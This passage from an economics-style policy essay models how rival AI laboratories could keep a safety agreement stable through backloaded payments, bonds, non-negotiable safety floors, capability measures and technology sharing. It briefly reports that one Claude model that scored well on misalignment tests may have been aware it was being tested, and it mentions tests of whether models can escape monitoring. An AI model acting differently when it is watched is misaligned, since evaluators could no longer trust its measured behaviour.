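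Weights are less helpful when parties care only about the total. With equal weights, moving a unit from Birch to Alder leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so many different schedules tie for best. Marimon and Werner (2021) extend the method to cases where the weights alone may not single out one solution. Such parties would have to specify the payments as well as the weights. In all these models the weights divide money or consumption. Letting the weights alter the safety specification is a separate problem.

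Models with a permanently growing party are rarer. *Optimal Insurance with Limited Commitment in a Finite Horizon* (Jeon, Koo and Park, 2019) studies an agent whose income fluctuates but grows on average, and who can leave at any date to live on that income. In the earlier models it builds on, the agent's pay starts much lower than it would if the agent could commit, and rises whenever the agent's income reaches a new high. A temporary fall in income doesn't reverse the rise, although pay drifts down between rises if the agent is less patient than the party paying it. The paper adds a final date, and the agreement does not unravel backwards from that date because the paying party can commit, which Birch cannot do.

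### Evidence from three Indian villages

Ligon, Thomas and Worrall tested the theory on farming households that help each other through bad years. A household with a good harvest is supposed to give some of it to its neighbours, but no court enforces this. The household gives if it values future help more than the grain it would give up.

*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) gives a numerical example in which two households each have a 10% chance of losing half their income in any year. With a discount factor above 0.965, they eventually insure each other fully. Between 0.855 and 0.965 they share only part of the risk, and below 0.855 they cannot sustain any help. Partial insurance looks much like credit. The unlucky household receives a transfer and then repays at a steady rate until only one of them has another bad year, when they forget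 the old debt and start again.

They used six years of survey data on 106 households in the southern Indian villages of Aurepalle, Shirapur and Kanzara. They used each household's first-year consumption to measure its starting weight, and predicted its consumption in later years from its actual income and the updating rule. They chose the discount factor, the dislike of risk and the penalty for reneging that fitted best. They compared the results with three other models. In one, households consume only their own income. In another, they insure each other fully. In the third, households can renege but transfers depend only on present circumstances, so nobody earns a larger future share by helping now. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual consumption.

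| Model | Aurepalle | Shirapur | Kanzara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own income only | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Full insurance | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Limited commitment without memory | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Limited commitment with updated weights | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Limited commitment clearly improves the predictions, but the updated weights, which produce the backloading, add much less. The village data are therefore stronger evidence that the temptation to leave shapes what people share than that people handle this temptation through backloading.

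The updating rule does better at explaining changes from year to year. When a household's share of village income changed, its share of consumption changed by about 28% as much in Aurepalle, 12% in Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara. When Ligon and colleagues fitted the model to such changes, it predicted 12.5%, 12.5% and 13%, which is very close in Shirapur and Kanzara but less than half the actual figure in Aurepalle. This version also overstated inequality, because wealthy households consumed less than it predicted. Ligon and colleagues suggest that richer households may be more averse to risk than the model assumes, that larger households may need less per person, or that leaving out savings distorted the results. Savings could well matter, since recorded income was 1.2 to 2.9 times consumption.

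In the pure insurance models, once a party has been on the point of leaving, earlier events no longer affect the terms. But Thomas and Worrall (2014) later found in *Dynamic Relational Contracts under Complete Information* that history still affects the terms when both parties also invest and dislike risk. They note that this fits the empirical evidence better.

The larger difficulty for AI developers is that a technological lead may last, whereas a household that gives grain this year may need some next year. Alder might expect never to need Birch's help again, and then only payments can keep it in the agreement. Employment is a closer comparison, since a worker's skills can raise her market wage permanently. In a survey of labour-market models, Thomas and Worrall report considerable empirical support for those in which only one side's commitment is limited.

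### When a later reward is not enough

Backloading leaves Birch with a debt to Alder, because Birch receives 6.44 a period until date 5 and only 4 a period after that. In the example Birch will accept the drop, since its outside option is worth only 2 a period. But the more the parties backload, the closer the payer comes to the point of leaving, and Ray's principal ends up exactly at that point. A small improvement in the payer's prospects outside the agreement could then end it just as Alder's reward falls due.

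Ray considers an employer who could dismiss a worker when the expensive phase begins and hire another on the cheap early terms. He finds that if replacement cost nothing, efficient agreements could not backload benefits at all. An employer may keep the worker because future workers would hear about the dismissal, or because finding and training a replacement is expensive. Birch can't replace Alder with an identical laboratory, which gives it a reason to keep its promises. It may also want to sign agreements with other developers, who would notice if it cheated Alder.

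When neither side can fully commit, postponing Alder's reward can weaken Birch's incentives later. In their 2010 study of joint investment, Thomas and Worrall show that the parties can still postpone rewards, but for only one of them, and the initial bargain determines which. The final phase in their model maximises the parties' joint value, rather than one party's share as in Ray's. Before that phase, the party waiting for its reward may invest more than is efficient, because it is already consuming nothing and can give the other side more in advance only by doing extra work. Alder could similarly contribute more than its share of joint safety research in the early years, though this would be somewhat inefficient.

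Alder may be unable to wait, however good the promise. If it needs at least 4 a period to pay its staff and run its computers, it can't accept 3.56. If it receives 4 a period until date 5 and 6 afterwards, the agreement is worth 51.8 to Alder and 48.2 to Birch, so Birch covers the difference. Allowing the parties to save doesn't help in Thomas and Worrall's model, at least when savings earn no more than the rate at which the parties discount the future. Alder might sell its future payments to a bank to raise cash now, but then it would no longer lose them by leaving, so the agreement would have to forbid such sales.

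Impatience has a similar effect. If Alder's discount factor were 0.8 while Birch's stayed at 0.9, Alder would need about 4.51 a period until date 5 to value the package as much as a steady 5. Birch's package would then be worth about 46. Ray notes that when parties differ in patience, it is more efficient to give the impatient one its benefits early. That conflicts with backloading when the impatient party is also the one that might leave, and Ray does not settle which consideration outweighs the other.

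A party that expects to dominate soon is even harder to hold. Alder may believe that each period brings a 20% chance of some development that makes the promised payments worthless, such as a breakthrough that leaves money with little value. A promise of 1 at date 5 is then worth 0.19 to Alder at signing instead of 0.59. Optimism about racing is just as damaging. If Alder expects to earn 6.5 a period alone from date 5 instead of 6, its outside option is worth 50.7 at signing, so it would reject a package worth 50 however the payments were spread over time. Birch would have to offer more in total, and the agreement would have to produce enough to cover the extra.

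When an agreement has more members, each can give up less to keep one from leaving. In the version of the updating rule that Ligon and colleagues derive for many households, everyone who isn't tempted to leave gives up the same proportion of consumption to retain those who are. Several laboratories could share the burden of retaining Alder in the same way. But the usual models assume that members leave one at a time. Bold objects in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* that if a whole group can coordinate, so can part of it. Alder and one ally could leave together and keep a smaller agreement between themselves. To keep them, the others would have to offer more than the smaller agreement would provide, and that may be more than either could get by leaving alone.

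### Bonds and hostages

Birch would not need to promise anything if Alder put up the money itself. Suppose Alder deposits a bond of 5.9 at the signing, which it forfeits if it leaves, and the bond earns interest at the parties' discount rate. By date 5 the bond has grown to 10, enough to pay Alder 1 a period indefinitely from then on. Together with an even share of 5, that gives Alder 6 a period, the same as under backloading.

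Backloading is therefore a bond that Alder pays in instalments and Birch holds. Labour economists have long compared backloading with upfront bonds. *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, a working paper from 1986, discusses the argument that firms need not pay more than the market wage to stop workers from shirking, because they could ask for a bond when the job starts. An upfront bond deters from the first day, whereas after one period of backloading Alder has given up only 1.44. With an upfront bond, Birch also gets 5 a period throughout and owes nothing later. Birch also learns something about Alder's plans from its willingness to post the bond, since a laboratory that intended to leave would not want to lose the deposit.

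Ancient rulers used people for the same purpose, handing over prominent subjects to guarantee their promises to release prisoners or evacuate territory. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applies the idea of hostages to business. It distinguishes credible commitments, in which partners take reciprocal steps to protect their relationship, from credible threats, in which one side acts alone to gain an advantage. Reciprocal bonds would fit Alder and Birch, since each worries about the other's good faith.

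A bond is weak if Birch holds it, because Birch might keep the money and end the agreement. At date 5, doing so would give Birch the bond plus its outside option of 20, while an even split is worth 50 to it. Birch would therefore keep to the agreement if the bond were 10, but not if it were more than 30. Good collateral is valuable to the party that gives it and useless to the party that holds it. A king's nephew given as a hostage fit that description better than money or computer chips do.

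A neutral holder avoids that temptation but has to be willing to confiscate the bond after a breach, perhaps from the most powerful laboratory in the world. It also has to know when a breach has occurred, and secret training is hard to detect, unlike open withdrawal. If Birch receives the forfeited bond, it is compensated for a real breach but also has a motive to allege a false one. If the money goes elsewhere, Birch loses that motive, but both laboratories then gain by hiding a breach from the holder and splitting the bond.

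A bond that covers the temptation to leave that the parties forecast at signing may be too small a few years later, if one of them grows faster than expected. If it turns out that Alder could earn 7 a period alone from date 5, the parties would need a bond of 20 instead of 10, and by then Alder would rather leave than add to it. They would therefore have to collect enough at the start to cover faster growth than they expect, which a laboratory short of cash can't afford.

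A large deposit does have a useful side effect, because money that Alder has in escrow can't buy the chips that would make leaving worthwhile. Ligon and colleagues point out that assets a household holds itself can make life outside the arrangement more attractive, while assets it leaves with neighbours in effect serve as a bond.

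## How can a safety specification adjust to growth without becoming less safe?

So far, Birch has kept Alder in the agreement by paying it. But Birch may run short of money, and Alder may prefer permission to build or release something that the specification forbids. Granting that permission may also cost Birch less.

### How a growing party can buy weaker limits

In the earlier case, Birch can transfer only 0.5 a period, so Alder gets at most 5.5 inside the agreement but could get 6 alone. Suppose the two can also relax the specification one step at a time. Each step raises Alder's payoff by 0.5 a period and lowers Birch's by 0.6, because Birch loses customers and faces more danger from accidents. Each step also adds one percentage point to the annual chance of a serious accident, which starts at 1%. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the negotiations.

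One step gives Alder the 6 it needs and leaves Birch with 3.9, well above the 2 it would get alone, so both agree. When Alder's outside option grows to 6.5, they agree to a second step for the same reason. Birch keeps agreeing through the fourth step, which leaves Alder with 7.5 and Birch with 2.1. By then the chance of a serious accident within ten years has risen from just under 10% to 40%, even though neither laboratory broke the agreement and both preferred every revision to a collapse.

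If the original limits had been non-negotiable, the agreement would have held only until Alder's outside option passed 5.5, instead of 7.5. A fixed floor prevents some agreements from holding, including some worth having. If a race carries an 8% chance of a serious accident each year, even the fully relaxed agreement, at 5%, is safer than the race that would follow if the floor made the agreement collapse.

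The case for a floor depends on what else the parties can trade. Suppose Birch could open part of its home market to Alder. Alder would gain 0.5 a period and Birch would lose 0.8. If Birch would lose only 0.6 by relaxing a safety limit, it will do that instead. With a floor in place, Birch opens its market and keeps 3.7, and the chance of an accident stays at 1%. The parties could also trade revenue, votes on the joint budget, rights to deploy certified systems, or priority for one party's goals among those that the specification permits. Deployment rights need care because they bring in revenue that can buy chips, which makes leaving the agreement more attractive later. Votes are safe to trade only if they don't extend to the floor.

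The two laboratories can't maintain the minimum safety level by themselves. When Alder asks for the first step below it, Birch would rather agree than lose the agreement, so requiring both to consent protects nobody. Someone who would bear the harm and receives none of the payment needs a veto. For companies, that could be a regulator. States have no regulator above them, but other signatories who would suffer from an accident could hold the veto.

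The floor should also limit the probability of harm rather than set a technical rule, because technical rules become outdated, while a limit on probability can stay the same as the rules beneath it change. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of a serious accident per year, and the parties run ten systems that each carry a 0.1% chance. If they later run twenty, each system's chance has to be about 0.05%, so the detailed rules become stricter while the floor stays the same.

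### Giving more weight to the party that predicts better

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) presents a theory of how to prioritise among permitted goals. Two parties with different goals and different beliefs about the world build one machine to act for both of them, and they want its policy to be efficient, or Pareto optimal. If the parties shared the same beliefs, such a policy would maximise a weighted sum of their interests with fixed weights, but Critch proves that the weights must change when their beliefs differ.

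Suppose party *j* starts with weight wⱼ. After the machine has made some observations, the party's weight becomes proportional to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations, given the machine's actions),

where Pⱼ is the probability that party *j* assigned to those observations in advance. The better a party predicted what the machine would see, the more the machine favours that party's goals from then on. The machine also uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that party.

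Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If they start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights move to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives her all of it. If the cake looks green, Bob gets all of it. In effect, Alice and Bob have bet on the color. Beforehand, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split. With fixed weights, at least one of them would always expect less than 27.

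Desai, Critch and Russell published a more general version in 2018, as *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, and tested a simple agent of this kind.

Rival laboratories could use such a bet. Alder might expect its new training method to cause few incidents, while Birch expects many. Both would then welcome a plan that gives Alder's goals more weight if incidents stay rare and Birch's more if they don't. The plan is attractive because whichever laboratory is right about the danger gains influence. But the weights can change very fast. If Alder makes three correct predictions with 90% confidence, and Birch was equally confident of the opposite each time, the ratio of Alder's weight to Birch's rises from 1 to 729.

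The theorem does not stop the favoured party from using its weight to pursue something dangerous. The parties would have to remove the forbidden actions from the machine's options first and apply the weights only to what remains. If the floor is set as a probability of harm, they also have to decide whose probability counts, since Alder and Birch may disagree about the same action. A cautious rule would allow an action only if it passes under both parties' beliefs.

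These weights change for a different reason from those in the previous section, which rose when a party would otherwise have left. Critch's theorem doesn't account for what the players could get without an agreement, which is the first limitation he lists. The two reasons can conflict, because the party that predicted badly loses priority and may want to leave. Parties that can leave can still bet on their disagreements, but only for smaller stakes. Suppose Alice and Bob can each walk away with something worth 10 once they have seen the cake's colour. If it looks red, Bob will leave rather than accept nothing. The robot could instead toss a coin, giving Alice the whole cake on heads and splitting it on tails. This is worth 10 to Bob, so he has no reason to leave if he must decide before the toss. If the robot favours Bob in the same way when the cake looks green, each of them expects 23.5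 beforehand. That is less than the 27 they would expect if neither could leave, but more than the 20 they would get from always splitting the cake.

### Ways to adjust the terms

The simplest way to adjust payments is a formula that ties Alder's share to a measure of its strength. The parties then don't have to bargain again, so Birch can't use a review to take back what it promised. But the formula also rewards Alder for growing. Suppose Alder could buy extra chips that it doesn't need while the agreement lasts, and that they would cost 0.3 a period and raise its outside option by 0.5. If the formula matches the outside option one for one, Alder gains 0.2 by buying them and Birch loses 0.5. The purchase wastes 0.3 and makes leaving more attractive to Alder. A formula that paid less than 0.6 for each unit increase in the outside option would remove the motive to buy the chips, but it might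 then pay too little to keep Alder in the agreement.

Scheduled reviews can deal with changes that no formula covers, but parties may act differently beforehand because they expect a review. *Climate Contracts* (2012), by the economist Bård Harstad, studies this problem in climate agreements where countries negotiate limits on emissions but each decides how much to invest in clean technology. Countries invest too little when an agreement is short or close to its end, because a country with good technology will have to accept deeper cuts in the next round. Harstad finds that stricter limits can restore the incentive to invest, especially in short agreements and near the end date.

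The same thing could happen to safety research. Suppose a testing tool costs Alder 4 to develop and saves it 1 a period until the next review. At the review, the other parties can claim the saving by asking Alder to contribute more. If the review is ten periods away, the savings are worth 6.5 and Alder develops the tool. If it is three periods away, they are worth 2.7 and Alder doesn't.

Frequent reviews are probably worse for AI than for climate. Investing in clean technology weakens a country's position in the next round of talks, but investing in chips and better models strengthens a laboratory's position. A laboratory that expects a review soon therefore has less reason to invest in safety and more reason to invest in capability. That favours long terms for the division of benefits. But a long agreement can break down if one party grows much faster than anyone expected, and technical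 rules can't wait ten years for an update. The parties could review the technical rules every few months and renegotiate the division of benefits only rarely.

An escape clause helps with temporary shocks. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Rosendorff and Milner argued that a clause letting a government suspend a trade obligation when domestic pressure becomes too strong must carry a penalty, or governments would use it all the time. Suppose that suspending its payments for a year is worth 1 to a laboratory in a normal year and 5 in a financial crisis. If the penalty is 3, the laboratory uses the clause only in a crisis. If the penalty is more than 5, the laboratory never uses the clause, and in a crisis it may leave the agreement altogether.

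That works for payments because the party that loses the money can be compensated. It doesn't work for the safety floor because if Alder pays Birch for permission to exceed a limit, the people who would suffer from an accident get nothing.

### What to measure

Limits and formulas both need a measure of capability, and most proposals for AI agreements use training compute. By December 2026 this measure had become quite poor. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argued against it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, using the company's own figures. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, with less than 10²⁶ operations. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI use that threshold to decide which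 models to regulate. Kaplan attributes the efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he expects that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ instead. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains more efficiently. A company is easier to believe when it argues for a rule that would bind it more tightly than when it argues for a looser one.

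Lowering the compute threshold solves only part of the problem. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, a joint article with Google DeepMind staff, points out that some uses of compute add far more capability than others. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, probably after additional training that used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's original training. Most rules also leave out some of the compute that matters. When a small model learns by imitating a large one, for example, the rules usually count only the small model's training. The article still doesn't recommend abandoning compute as a measure, because regulators can estimate it before training begins, audit it afterwards and compare it across companies.

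Two weeks before Kaplan wrote, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a different gauge, *pretraining loss* (Pachocki, 2026). It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. He proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

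Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The figures 机器之心 took from his article show how much this matters. AECI is Anthropic's index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
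| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, so their figures can't be compared. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic divides words into more pieces, which makes its loss per piece look lower. A naive common limit would therefore bind Anthropic first, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to oppose one. These differences don't affect the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3, which are both OpenAI models.

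Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be less safe. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining scored better in automated tests for misaligned behaviour. He treats this as preliminary evidence, partly because the best-scoring model may also have been the most aware that it was being tested.

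The relation between loss and capability also changes over time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. The models' measured capabilities did not speed up as much. If Alder's payments had depended on its loss, they would suddenly have grown much faster than its abilities.

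An index such as AECI avoids some of these problems by combining many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for putting different tests on one scale. But Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no existing scale has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. A formula that paid Alder a fixed sum per point would then be arbitrary. The parties could avoid this by using the index only to decide whether a model has passed a threshold, which requires them to agree on the order of models but not on the distances between them. They would still need new tests regularly, because capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

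Any limit on finished models also lets a party accumulate progress without using it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, on balance favour a limit on loss, but warn that developers would keep finding better algorithms and that any developer who broke the agreement could start using them all at once. Under such a limit, Alder's outside option would keep improving while its measured capability stayed the same.

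An alternative is to limit the research itself. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of compute that a company uses to improve capabilities. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define what would count towards the cap. They would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. But a cap on the share lets a company do more capabilities research as its compute grows. If Alder doubles its stock of chips, 15% of the new stock is as much as 30% of the old one.

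For the limits, Kaplan's approach of combining several measures is probably best. He would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and estimates of how much AI contributes to AI research. Payments need different measures because they depend on what Alder could expect outside the agreement. Birch may learn more about that from Alder's chips, customers and cash than from any test of Alder's models.

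### When a party misreports its strength

Alder knows its own strength better than Birch does, and its temptation to misreport depends on how Birch uses the information. If payments rise with strength, Alder gains by overstating it. Critch notes a similar temptation among players who jointly own a machine, where one may exaggerate what she could get without a deal to win more weight. If limits tighten with strength, Alder gains by understating it. Using a single measure for both payments and limits could make the two temptations cancel out. If Alder gained 0.3 in payments for each extra unit of capability it reported and lost 0.3 from tighter limits, it would gain nothing by misreporting in either direction. Separate measures may be more accurate, but they lose this balance.

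Private information can also destroy an agreement that passes the joint test. Suppose Birch now has enough money to pay Alder to stay, and gets 2 a period if Alder leaves. Birch doesn't know whether Alder could get 5 or 6 a period alone, and thinks there is a 25% chance that it is 6. If Birch offers 6, Alder certainly stays and Birch keeps 4. If Birch offers 5, it keeps 5 when Alder could get only 5 alone, but gets 2 when Alder could get 6, which averages 4.25. Birch therefore offers 5, and one time in four Alder leaves, even though the two would have had 10 together and have 8 apart. Alder can't prevent this by saying that it could get 6, because it would say so even if it could get only 5.

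Once the chance that Alder is strong exceeds one third, Birch does better by offering 6. A weak Alder then gets 1 a period more than it needs, an excess economists call an *information rent*. Birch must therefore choose between offering more than Alder may need and risking the agreement. An independent measurement of Alder's outside option would be worth up to 0.5 a period to Birch, since with full knowledge it could offer 5 or 6 as needed and keep 4.75 on average.

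Taking turns does not fully solve this problem if the parties can leave, even if they are patient. *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking*, by Caro Burnett and Carrasco, shows this for partners who repeatedly make joint decisions without payments. Each partner privately knows how much it cares about today's decision. To keep their claims honest, a partner that gets more say today has to accept less later. If nobody can leave, very patient partners come close to the ideal outcome. If they can leave, no partner can promise to accept less than it would get by leaving, so they always fall short of the ideal by some minimum amount, however patient they are.

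Control keeps passing back and forth between two partners if both have an outside option, but if only one does, that partner eventually makes every decision. This is a good reason to keep the safety floor out of any such exchange of influence, because the stronger laboratory might otherwise end up setting it alone.

In economics, the *ratchet effect* is a classic explanation for why people understate their strength. A worker who reveals that a task is easy may soon be given a higher target, so able workers hide their ability. A laboratory that reports a more efficient training method may similarly face a tighter limit or have to contribute more at the next review. Suppose an honest report would bring Alder a one-time benefit of 3, such as quicker approval of its next system, but a loss of 1 per period from the next review on. If the review comes in the next period, the losses are equivalent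 to 9 today, so Alder keeps quiet. If the agreement protects Alder's terms for twelve periods, the losses are equivalent to 2.8, so Alder reports. Fixing terms for longer therefore encourages honest reports, as well as protecting the parties' investments.

In *Turning the Ratchet*, Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025) ask when an employer who can promise terms for only one period can still persuade workers to reveal their ability. This is difficult with one worker, because the employer has little to lose by exploiting what it has learned. An employer with many workers can win their trust by keeping its promises publicly, because if it breaks its word to one, those who have not yet revealed their ability never will. For patient players, the best arrangement is for workers to reveal either nothing or, gradually, everything. Which is best depends on whether future revelations are worth more to the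 employer than its promises cost.

This protection would be weaker in an AI agreement, which has only a few large members and so fewer future revelations to lose. In Ekmekci and colleagues' model, the employer rewards honesty soon after a worker reveals his ability, because later promises are less credible. This conflicts with backloading, which delays rewards. Early rewards also carry a risk in the model, since a less able worker could claim to be able, collect the reward and quit. An agreement meant to secure both honesty and loyalty from Alder would have to reward them separately.

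The parties can do more to deter false reports. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a developer could let its pretraining loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't choose products by their loss. To look weak on a broad index of abilities, it would have to sell a worse product or lie outright, and auditors could catch the lie. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Such access would make an agreement depend less on what each party chooses to report. The evaluators would also have to protect commercial secrets, or Alder would have a good reason to keep them out.

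An agreement that protects a party from the ratchet effect must still respond to what that party reports. If Alder reveals an ability that makes the existing rules unsafe, the rules have to change immediately, even if Alder was promised twelve years without a review. The other parties can still promise to cover Alder's loss. If the new rules cost it 1 a period, they can pay it 1 a period out of revenue. This is expensive, and Alder might exaggerate the loss, but the cost falls on the tradable terms and leaves the floor unchanged.

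## Can a leader hold the others in by sharing technology or profits?

Leaders also sometimes have reason to offer a laggard some of their technology or a share of their future profits. A laggard may keep racing even when it expects to lose, and its accidents can hurt everyone. The offer might persuade it to stop.

### A deal that keeps the gap constant

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states that accumulate discoveries about AI, with one starting ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1 and may produce a discovery or an accident that harms both states. They then see the results, and the leader decides how many discoveries to share. At some unknown point, a discovery produces transformative AI and the race ends. The state that gets it first gains in every later period, and the other loses. Ordinary discoveries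 also bring benefits in every later period, and the states split the benefit of those they both have.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap never changes. The leader shares nothing after the final discovery. If the leader withholds a transfer or the laggard does research, both return to racing permanently. The leader gains because it is sure to finish first, and the laggard gets tested technology without having to develop it. Both avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused.

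In one example, the discount factor is 0.95 and a discovery yields 0.9 a period. Research succeeds 40% of the time, and one discovery in ten produces transformative AI. The payoff is 1 a period for winning and −4 for losing. The deal works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind.

A laggard with no hope of winning accepts the deal because it gains more from the free discoveries than from its own research. Catching up by one discovery gives it half of 0.9 in every later period, which is worth 8.55 today. Research offers a 40% chance of that, worth 3.42, minus 1.25 for the research itself and expected accidents. The net gain is about 2.2 each period, so the laggard would keep researching without the deal. The deal's free discoveries are worth about 3.1 a period to it. A laggard only one discovery behind refuses because it has a good chance of winning the larger prize.

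The leader, by contrast, has a reason to break the deal. Handing over a discovery halves the leader's own benefit from it, so withholding one saves the leader 8.55. A leader that was certain to win would lose less than that in the race that followed, so it would break the deal. The danger of being overtaken is large enough to make the leader keep the deal with a gap of two, but not with a gap of three.

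Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It depends on high stakes. If the harm from losing the race is 1 a period instead of 4, the laggard accepts the deal at any gap, but the leader has too little to fear and breaks it at every gap. If the ordinary benefits are small, a distant laggard gives up without compensation, and if they are very large, no gap suits both sides. When accidents are harmful enough, the leader keeps the deal however far ahead it is, solely to stop the laggard's research.

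Paying the laggard cash to stop racing can fail in cases where sharing technology works. The gap widens with every discovery the leader makes, until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and resumes racing while it still has a chance, so the deal can unravel like an agreement with a known end date. This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is probably far off. With other discovery rates and timelines, cash works and sharing technology does not.

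The deal can also work despite some secrecy. If the leader can't observe the laggard's research, the laggard may still comply, because research is expensive and it receives the leader's discoveries anyway. If the laggard can't observe the leader's discoveries, the two can agree on one transfer every few periods. But the laggard then can't tell an unlucky leader with nothing left to share from a dishonest one, so the deal may end even if nobody cheated.

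Two features of the model make the deal look safer than it probably is for AI. First, a state's chance of making a discovery in the model doesn't depend on how much it already knows. If better AI systems speed up research, a gap of two discoveries could soon become impossible to close, and the leader would lose its reason to share. Second, the laggard in the model accepts certain defeat at the end in return for benefits along the way, but a state that expects transformative AI within a few years has little time to enjoy those benefits.

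### When a reward strengthens the recipient

Suppose Alder is now the leader and wants Birch to stop racing. Birch gets 3 a period inside the agreement and could get 3.5 by leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 30 and leaving is worth 35, so Alder has to make up the difference of 5.

Alder offers Birch chips that would earn it 1 a period in permitted uses, so staying is now worth 40. But Birch would keep the chips if it left, and in a race they would earn it 1.5 a period, so leaving is worth 50. Leaving now beats staying by 10, up from 5 before the gift. If Alder instead offers access to a model that it runs on its own computers, also worth 1 a period, Birch loses the access when it leaves. Staying is then worth 40 and leaving is still worth 35, so Birch stays.

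A reward helps keep its recipient in an agreement only if it raises the value of staying more than the value of leaving. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a related danger. In its model, when rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so help that closes the gap could lead it to use that technology.

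The chips have the opposite effect on Alder, which has more reason to keep its promises because racing against a stronger Birch is less attractive. If Birch's gain in a race comes entirely at Alder's expense, the sum of their outside options does not change, and the joint test is no harder to pass, though Alder has to pay Birch more on top of the chips. But hosted access leaves Alder free to advance until Birch can no longer credibly threaten to race, and then to switch the access off. The deal in Stafford and Trager's model avoids both problems by making up only the ground that the laggard would otherwise lose.

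| Reward | What the recipient keeps if it leaves | Who is most likely to renege, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in instalments | Savings, and anything it has bought | The leader, once the recipient can no longer catch up |
| Access to a hosted model | What it has learned from using the model | The leader, at any time |
| Chips | The chips, until they are obsolete | The recipient, after delivery |
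| Model weights | A permanent copy of the model | The recipient, after delivery |
| Know-how | Everything its researchers have learned | The recipient, after learning it; the leader, by holding back its best findings |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model without the owner. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that capabilities shared this way become practically impossible to recall once they have spread widely. Cloud computing is easier to control, because the provider can adjust or withdraw it. Cash lies in between, because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most, including chips. If Alder pays Birch 1 a period, and Birch puts 0.4 of it into chips that add 0.08 a period to its prospects outside the agreement, then after seven payments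 Birch does better by leaving than by staying.

The danger of a reward also depends on what the recipient already has. Dennis and colleagues point out that chips are of limited use without skilled engineers, and that training methods are of limited use without chips. The same shipment of chips could therefore be harmless in a country with no AI industry and dangerous in one that lacks only chips. Hosted access has a different weakness. It is worth only as much as its advantage over what the recipient can get elsewhere, so if a free model is nearly as good, the threat to cut off access is a weak deterrent.

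It would be better still to give Birch a way to punish Alder that did not help Birch to race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a favourable form of agreement in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Birch could then stop Alder even after falling far behind, without improving its own outside option. This would work only if the keys covered all of Alder's important computers and Alder could not build others in secret. Dennis and colleagues caution that controls built into chips still need substantial research.

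### Promises to share the profits

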